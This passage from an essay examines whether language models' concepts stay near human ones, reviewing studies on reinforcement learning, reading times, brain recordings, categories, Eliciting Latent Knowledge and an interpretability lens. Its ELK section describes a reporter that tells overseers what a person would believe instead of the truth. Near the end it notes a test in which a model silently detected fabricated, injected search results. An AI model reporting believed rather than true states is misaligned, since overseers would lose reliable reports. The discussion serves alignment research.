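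Christiano also expects copying to matter less as prediction approaches perfection. Most people need to break 17 × 24 into 340 + 68 before they can reach 408. A model that can compute 408 in one pass gains only a tiny amount of extra computation from the intermediate steps. A model that could predict where a person's reasoning would end before reading any of it would have just as little use for the steps. It would then do its thinking in order to predict the text, rather than by copying the person's reasoning. But Christiano expects AI to transform the world well before models get that good, so for the models that matter most he regards the balance between the two as an empirical question. His argument therefore supports expecting copying to keep models near human concepts for a while, but nobody knows how long.

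### Discoveries that nobody has written down

Log loss does not reward a model for an idea that has not affected the text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue more broadly that in fields such as mathematics, programming and science, AI systems have learned nearly all they can from human data, and that new insights cannot be found in it. They point out that a system trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago might have approached a physics problem with Newton's mechanics, and one trained on reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained it in terms of spirits.

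People also write down results they can't explain. By the late 1850s, astronomers had published evidence that Mercury's orbit was turning about 40 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's law predicted, and Einstein's theory of gravity explained the difference in 1915. But a model predicting astronomers' tables could have lowered its loss as much by adding a fixed correction to Mercury's orbit as by learning Einstein's theory. As with Kepler's ellipses, the text would have contained a reason to revise the old concepts, but the model would have had little reward for finding the new ones.

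Chess allows a direct comparison between learning from human games, as Maia did, and learning by self-play, as AlphaZero did. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that people lacked. They searched its internal activity for directions that distinguished the lines of play it chose from the ones it rejected. They kept a direction only if another network could learn it from example positions and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than it fitted human games.

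Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. All four improved. The sample was small, and practice may explain some of the gain, but the result suggests that AlphaZero had gained knowledge from self-play that strong players lacked but could learn.

That supports Silver and Sutton, but it is poor evidence about whether such concepts are within human reach, because Schut and colleagues had discarded any that a second network couldn't learn. Better puzzle scores also don't show whether the new concepts refine the ones grandmasters already use or group positions differently.

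### Training beyond human text

Many current language models are trained both to predict text and to succeed at tasks. After pre-training, developers give a model problems in mathematics or programming, let it make many attempts, and use a program to check the answers. Training then makes successful attempts more likely, whether or not a person would have reasoned that way. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, which learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

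A concept in a model trained first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning could have come from either stage. The arguments that predicting text may keep a model's concepts near human ones still apply to the finished model if reinforcement learning only makes it use what it learned from text more reliably, but they apply less if reinforcement learning can add abilities that the base model lacked.

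Yue and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability. They measured how many problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with chance p of solving a problem on each attempt has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k of solving it at least once. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the base models when k was small, but the base models did better when k was large.

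An example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Problem A, each attempt | Problem B, each attempt | Average solved in 1 attempt | Average solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Training has made the model much better at problem A, but the model has lost the rare approach that sometimes solved B. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning of the trained ones, and concluded that the base model limits what the trained one can do. They saw this pattern across several model families and training algorithms, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

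However, allowing many attempts can make a base model look more capable than it is. In some mathematics competitions, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Lucky guesses are much less of a problem in programming, where a solution has to pass tests. It is also hard to say what a base model "can" do, because it gives every possible text some probability, however small.

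*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that training with a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks that often runs from easier to harder, can take a model beyond what its base model can do. A curriculum might help by making successes frequent enough to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in ten million attempts, 1,000 attempts have only a 0.01% chance of producing a success. If practice on easier problems first raises the rate to one in a thousand, the chance becomes 63%. Repeating this process could train the model to routinely produce a solution that the base model would almost never have produced.

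Neither side's test measures concepts. A model might solve new problems by combining familiar ideas in longer sequences, as in the experiments with invented facts. It might also solve them more reliably because it has developed a new internal variable that distinguishes promising approaches from dead ends. To find out, researchers would have to compare the internal variables of the base and trained models and check whether any new variable affected the answers.

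Yue and colleagues did find that distillation, in which a model trains on text written by a stronger one, can add reasoning patterns that the base model lacked. Distillation can use ordinary next-token prediction, so the limit they found for reinforcement learning isn't a general limit on what a model can learn from prediction. What a model can learn this way depends on who or what wrote the text. If the stronger model has a category that people lack, and that category affects what it writes, learning the category would help another model predict its writing.

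Training on machine-written text can remove distinctions as well as add them. Suppose each new batch of training text comes entirely from a model trained on the previous batch, and a rare distinction appears in an average of three documents per batch. There is about a 5% chance that the next batch won't contain it, and then no later model can learn it from this source. Over many rounds, chance alone would remove more and more rare distinctions and leave coarser concepts. Keeping some human text in every batch protects against this. If developers instead keep only the machine-written solutions that pass a check, the distinctions that survive are the ones that help solve problems.

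The argument from human words also weakens as AI-generated text enters the training data, because a growing share of the words that a model has to predict will not have been chosen by people for people. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) points out that human language has to work for listeners with limited memory who take in words one after another. Training a model to write code or solve mathematical problems doesn't necessarily favour text that people find easy to follow. The paper suggests that this may help explain why many leading models use constructions that English grammar allows but people seldom use and struggle to understand. An odd construction can still express a familiar concept, so this is evidence about wording more than about concepts.

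Recent base models are a less clean test than older ones of what human text alone can teach. A base model has had no reinforcement learning of its own, but if it learned from web pages that other models wrote, some of its concepts may come indirectly from those models' reinforcement learning. To find concepts that come purely from predicting human text, researchers would need to train on text from before such models were widely used, or know which documents machines had written.

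## Whether better predictors become less like human readers

If predicting human text keeps a model's concepts close to human ones, better predictors should resemble people at least as much as worse ones do. Researchers have tested this by comparing models with people's reading times, brain activity and category judgments, with mixed results.

### Reading times

A word's surprisal is a model's log loss on that word alone, so a word the model gave a probability of one sixteenth has a surprisal of 4 bits. People tend to read surprising words more slowly. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites a 2024 study of more than 2.2 million measurements in which reading time rose by about the same amount for each extra bit of surprisal.

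Researchers can therefore use surprisal to compare a model's expectations with a reader's. They first predict each word's reading time from simple features, such as its length and position in the sentence. They then add the model's surprisal and see how much the predictions improve.

In early studies of small models, those with lower log loss usually predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse for larger ones. They tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on two collections of reading times. In one, 181 people read ten stories at their own pace, one word at a time. In the other, an eye tracker recorded ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials. In every family, the fit to reading times got steadily worse as the models grew.

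The larger models were especially poor at predicting reading times for names, other nouns and adjectives. On most of these words, average surprisal was over 2 bits lower for the largest models than for the smallest, but people still slowed down. For example, a large model gives "Presley" a probability of almost 1 after "Elvis". Oh and Schuler cite evidence that people nevertheless take longer to read "Elvis Presley" than "a singer", because the name brings many associations to mind. Part of the mismatch may come from work that readers do after recognising a word, which has little to do with predicting it.

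Getting the names wrong also distorts the predictions for other words. Suppose readers spend an extra 40 milliseconds on a name and 8 on *and*. A small model gives the two words surprisals of 10 bits and 2 bits, so a rate of 4 milliseconds per bit fits both. A large model also gives *and* 2 bits, but gives the name only 7. At the same rate, it predicts 28 milliseconds for the name, which is too low. Raising the rate to 5.7 milliseconds per bit corrects the name but makes the prediction for *and* 11 milliseconds, which is too high. Oh and Schuler found both kinds of error.

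Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data*, traced the effect mainly to rare words. They divided the words in four collections of reading times into fifths by frequency. In all four, the smaller models' advantage was greatest on the rarest fifth. They also compared Pythia models at different stages of training. For the first 1,000 steps, or about two billion tokens, models of all sizes gave words similar surprisals, and their fit to reading times improved. After that, the larger models kept getting better at predicting rare words, and the fit got worse. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, had found that most models' fit peaked at about the same point. Two billion tokens is more than ten times the number of words a typical child has encountered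 by the age of 12.

To find out what helps the larger models with rare words, Oh and colleagues limited how much of the preceding text each model was given. This made every model worse at predicting rare words, and the larger ones worsened the most. Larger models evidently rely more on earlier parts of a text, and also learn stronger links between neighbouring words.

Memory can explain all of this without any difference in concepts. Surprisal is a single number per word, and it can be low for several reasons. A model might give "oseltamivir", an antiviral drug, a high probability because it has inferred that the writer has influenza, or because that word often followed "prescribed me" in its training text. The worse fit to reading times shows that training on more human text can make a model's predictions less like a human reader's, but it is not evidence of finer or cross-cutting concepts,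 because reading times can't distinguish these two cases.

### Inner layers

These comparisons used only each model's final predictions. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, and Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, tested what the earlier layers would predict. They used a method called the logit lens, which feeds a layer's activity straight into the output layer and skips the layers in between. They applied it to 21 open models and 15 sets of human data, and repeated the tests on 14 of the models with a version of the method that corrects for differences between layers.

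The best layer depended on what the researchers measured:

| Human data | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at each word (editorials) | 16.5 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| Time before pressing the button (stories) | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Time choosing the next word from two options (stories) | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |
| N400 brain signal (a 2007 dataset) | 0.9 | 9.9 | 27.7 |

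Higher scores mean surprisal improved the predictions more. The N400 is a change in scalp voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Early layers tended to fit quick responses, and later layers slower ones.

When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer, larger models generally fit the human data at least as well as smaller ones. However, larger models still did worse at predicting how long people took to choose between two words on the stories. They also did worse for several of the 13 languages in a further test.

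Choosing the best layer favors large models because they have more layers to choose from, and the models in this study had between 6 and 64. *The Depth of a Prediction* points out that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer and measured its fit on the same data. But in the larger models, typically around 80% of inner layers beat the best final-layer score in the same family, so the main result is unlikely to depend on a few lucky layers.

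A better objection is that early layers may match human readers because they have less information. The surprisals from these layers resemble those of a simple model that uses only the previous word. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that limited working memory also keeps readers from using much context. If so, the early layers of a large model resemble human readers for much the same reason that small models do.

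This suggests that early layers summarize the context more coarsely than the final layer does, and that their summary is closer to what a reader uses before looking at the next word. A large model could therefore start with something like a reader's expectations and refine them. But later layers may also discard information from earlier ones, so the results don't show that the final layer's categories are finer than a reader's.

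Later work supports the general pattern. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which shallow layers best matched ordinary reading and deeper ones best matched the difficulty of complicated syntax. *The Depth of a Prediction* measures the average depth at which a word's surprisal changes. If the surprisal falls by 4 bits at layer 2 and another 4 at layer 10, the average depth is 6. This depth also helps predict how long people take to read the word.

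### Brain recordings

Large models do better in comparisons with brain activity. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) compared 23 models with fMRI scans, which track brain activity through changes in blood flow. This kind of comparison measures how similar a model's activity is for each pair of texts, does the same for people's brain activity, and checks whether the same pairs are similar in both. The resemblance increased with model size and the amount of training data.

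As with reading times, inner layers often match brain activity better than the last layer does. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) found this for 14 open models, using brain scans of people trying to understand sentences. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) found the best match at intermediate layers in all three models it tested, both when people spoke and when they listened.

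Many brain studies instead fit a weighted sum of a model's internal variables to the brain signal. Kuribayashi and colleagues warn that this can favour larger models just because they have more variables. *The Depth of a Prediction* cites 2026 research in which larger models' internal variables predicted reading better mainly because there were more of them. Untrained networks of the same size achieved much of the same accuracy. An untrained network has learned nothing from text, so its success can't come from human concepts. This objection is weaker for the comparison of 23 models, which measured similarities and fitted no weights.

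*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) describes another dispute, over what explains the resemblance between models and brains. Some researchers take it as a sign that the brain also works by predicting the next word. Antonello and Huth argued in 2023 that models and brains may share useful features without sharing a goal. Both explanations are compatible with the anchoring view, which only requires the features to be similar.

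*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tested whether resemblance to the brain matters by creating models whose activity matched the brain's less well. These models did worse on linguistic tasks, and the paper concludes that a model needs to be brain-like to handle language well. The change may instead have removed basic information about language that any competent model would need, whether or not it resembled a brain.

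A model could predict brain responses very well and still have finer concepts than people do. If part of the brain responds to how severe an illness is, a model that tracks both severity and the virus responsible will predict that response as well as one that tracks only severity, because the fitted weights can ignore the virus. A good match therefore counts against concepts that are much coarser than human ones, or that group things so differently that the human category can't be recovered.

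### Categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared human and model categories more directly. They digitised three classic psychology studies from the 1970s in which people judged how well items fitted categories such as furniture or birds. The studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers took the internal representations of these items from more than 40 models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, and had an algorithm use them to sort the items into as many groups as people used.

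On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the groups scored about 0.45 when the algorithm used each model's input representations of single words, and about 0.55 when it used the best inner layer. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. The closest match to human categories in this comparison therefore came from a model trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, rather than to predict the next token.

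The models did worse on distinctions within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a bat and an orange a more typical fruit than a squash. For most models, the correlation with people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. In this respect the models' representations seem coarser than people's. But Shani and colleagues tested typicality by comparing representations of single words at the input layer, before the model had processed any context. The information might be elsewhere in the model, where a trained probe could find it.

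The study also measured how efficiently a set of categories summarises the items. Its score is

> bits needed to give an item's category + β × average squared distance of items from their category's centre

where β sets the relative importance of the two terms and a lower total is better. With eight items divided evenly between two categories, giving the category takes 1 bit. With four categories it takes 2 bits, but the items in each category can be more alike. Shani and colleagues report that models manage this trade-off more efficiently than people do. They suggest that human categories look inefficient because they preserve nuances that people find useful.

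The comparison may be biased towards the models. It measures distance in a model's own internal space, and the algorithm that forms the model's groups works by making those distances small. Human categories will nearly always look inefficient when scored in that space, just as a library arranged by subject would score badly on how well it sorts books by height.

More importantly, the sorting test cannot detect finer concepts, because it gives the model only as many groups as people used. A model that distinguishes twenty kinds of bird still has to put them into a few groups. A better test would let the algorithm form many more groups and check how many fall inside a single human category. The model's categories would be finer than human ones if nearly all the groups did, and would cut across human ones if many small groups mixed fruit with furniture. Since very small groups can fall inside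 one category by chance, the test would also need randomly formed groups for comparison.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 4,442 words. The models were close to people on dimensions such as emotion but not on sensory and motor ones. GPT-4 was closer than GPT-3.5, partly because its training included images. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), models inferred concepts from prompts, and the resulting representations predicted human judgments and resembled brain activity. Both studies measured how well models reproduce human distinctions, so a model could not have scored higher by making additional ones.

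### Finding human concepts in a stronger model

Even if stronger models develop finer concepts, people may still be able to find their own concepts inside those models. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth put the probability at about 10% that AI would turn out aligned if developers just kept scaling up whatever worked. That depends partly on whether a sufficiently powerful predictor would learn human values just by modelling the world.

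A predictor with enough computing power to simulate low-level physics would need no concept of a tree or a person, because following the particles would already predict everything that trees and people do. Its concepts would count as finer in the sense used here, since someone who knew where every particle was could in principle work out which things were trees. But the function g that identifies trees from particle positions would be extremely long, whereas the g for the temperature of a gas is short because it only has to average the energy of the particles. Human values would be present only inside the simulated people, and finding them there would be as hard as reading them from real brains.

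No text predictor is close to this limit. A glass of water contains about 10²⁵ molecules, which is more than a hundred trillion for each parameter of the largest model that Oh and Schuler tested. A predictor with far less computing power has to work with summaries, and the natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect some of them to match human ones. Wentworth has since said that the things people care about are very likely natural abstractions, but that he is less sure about human values themselves.

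### What is true and what a person would believe

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu consider how to get an AI to report what it knows. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which describes the main difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the standard example, an AI predicts what a camera will show in a room with a diamond. Researchers train a second component, called the reporter, to read the AI's internal activity and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

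The reporter could learn to do this in two ways. A direct translator puts the AI's information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. When people can tell from the video what happened, both give the same answers, so training on those cases can't favour one over the other.

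A predictor of human text has a reason to track both what is true and what people believe. Suppose half the patients on the health forum have influenza, and their doctors' diagnoses are right 80% of the time. Doctors who diagnose influenza prescribe an antiviral in 90% of cases, and other doctors do so in 10%. A laboratory test later comes back positive for 95% of patients with influenza and 5% of the others. The posts mention both the prescription and the test result. An ideal predictor's average loss then depends on what it tracks:

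| What the predictor tracks | Loss on the prescription (bits) | Loss on the test result (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the doctor believes | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Only whether the patient has influenza | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.29 |

A model gets the lowest loss by tracking both the actual situation and the writer's view of it, provided that the text contains enough clues to each. The chess model Maia-2 did something similar when predicting weak players' blunders, since it still represented the threats those players overlooked.

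Predicting people's words rewards a model for representing what they think, which helps anyone looking for human concepts inside a stronger model. But it also makes it easy to mistake the human belief for the truth. Suppose researchers train a probe to detect influenza, using diagnoses from doctors who are right 80% of the time as labels. A probe that reads the doctor's belief matches every label, while one that reads the actual infection matches only 80%, so training favours the probe that repeats the doctors' mistakes.

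Removing the mistaken labels doesn't solve the problem, because if the researchers keep only cases where the doctor was right, both probes score 100% and nothing in the data favours the true one. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about training a language model to answer questions truthfully. Mistakes in the example answers teach the model to say what the questioner believes, and removing them only makes telling the truth score equally well.

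ARC considered several ways to make training favour the direct translator. Some proposals rely on the idea that a human simulator should also be useful for other tasks that involve predicting people. ARC replies in *ELK prize results* that training could produce a disguised human simulator that does badly on those tasks and whose workings are too obscure for anyone to use. Another proposal penalises a reporter that would work with many different predictors, as a human simulator might. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that first tests whether the predictor behaves as expected.

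These worst-case arguments show that a training method could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would. They also depend on people having no better source of answers. In the influenza example, researchers could test 100 patients in a laboratory. The doctors would be wrong about roughly 20 of them, and the probe that reads the infection would clearly do better on those cases. This works because a test for influenza already exists. If an AI has information that nobody can check, researchers have no such cases to train on.

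### How much a model can put into words

Either picture would be easier to read out of a model if the model represented most of what it uses in terms that match human words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, measures how much of a model's activity matches human words in this way. Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model.

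The method, which the paper calls the Jacobian lens, improves on the logit lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in activity affects the model's output at the current token and at later ones, then averaged this over a thousand texts. The average is a matrix J, and

> score for each word = output weights × J × activity at the layer

before some rescaling. A high score means that the activity tends to make the model say that word at some point, though perhaps not in the current text. Each word therefore has its own direction in the model's activity. About 25 of these directions are typically active at a time in the middle layers. The researchers call the part of the activity made up of such small combinations the J-space.

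The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, but it had a large effect on reasoning. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model activated the direction for *spider* without writing the word. Replacing that direction with the one for *ant* changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar replacements changed the answer as expected for 70% of 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step.

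A further experiment tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of the activity. The researchers built a representation of each intermediate step without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part made up only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. When the researchers also stopped the swapped concept from re-entering the J-space, swapping the outside part changed the answer in only 6% of trials.

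The model hardly used the J-space for other tasks. The researchers gave it a Spanish passage and replaced *Spanish* with *French* in its J-space. When they asked it to name an author, it named a French one instead of a Spanish one, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Similarly, the character count that Claude uses for line breaks appeared in the J-space when someone asked how long a line was, but not when the model was simply continuing a text.

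To see how much ordinary prediction depends on these directions, the researchers removed the ten most active at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across enough layers, the model became almost unable to answer questions with an unstated intermediate step. Its next-token predictions changed far less at most positions in ordinary text. The predictions that changed often depended on something the model had inferred about the whole passage, such as the topic of a medical paper. The results on factual recall were mixed. The model kept its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test but lost much of its score on a trivia test where it had to produce the answer itself. Anthropic nevertheless writes, in a summary for general readers, that the J-space is not involved in speaking fluently or recalling simple facts.

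Much of a model's activity outside the J-space carries low-level information about syntax and the model's own bookkeeping, which linguists and programmers can describe. The 10% figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 90% consists of concepts beyond human understanding. The figure also measures variation in activity rather than information, and a single feature can vary a lot while conveying very little. The lens misses concepts that take several tokens to name, so it probably underestimates how much the model can put into words.

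A concept inside the J-space may also be unfamiliar to people. After reading a list of animals, the model activated the names of many animals, including some that had not yet appeared. It was apparently using a set of words to represent a category. An unusual combination of familiar words could likewise represent a category that people have never named.

The lens can sometimes reveal an assessment that does not appear in the model's answer. In one test, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, and the model ignored them without comment. Words such as "fake" and "injection" were prominent in its J-space as it read the results, which showed that it had recognised the deception. The researchers could confirm this interpretation because they knew the results were false. Otherwise, they could not have determined from those words alone whether the model was right or was tracking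 what a suspicious person would think.

A direct question can bring information into the J-space, as one did with the character count. But researchers would need to know what to ask. If a category has no name, they would first have to find some sign of it in the model's activity or predictions.
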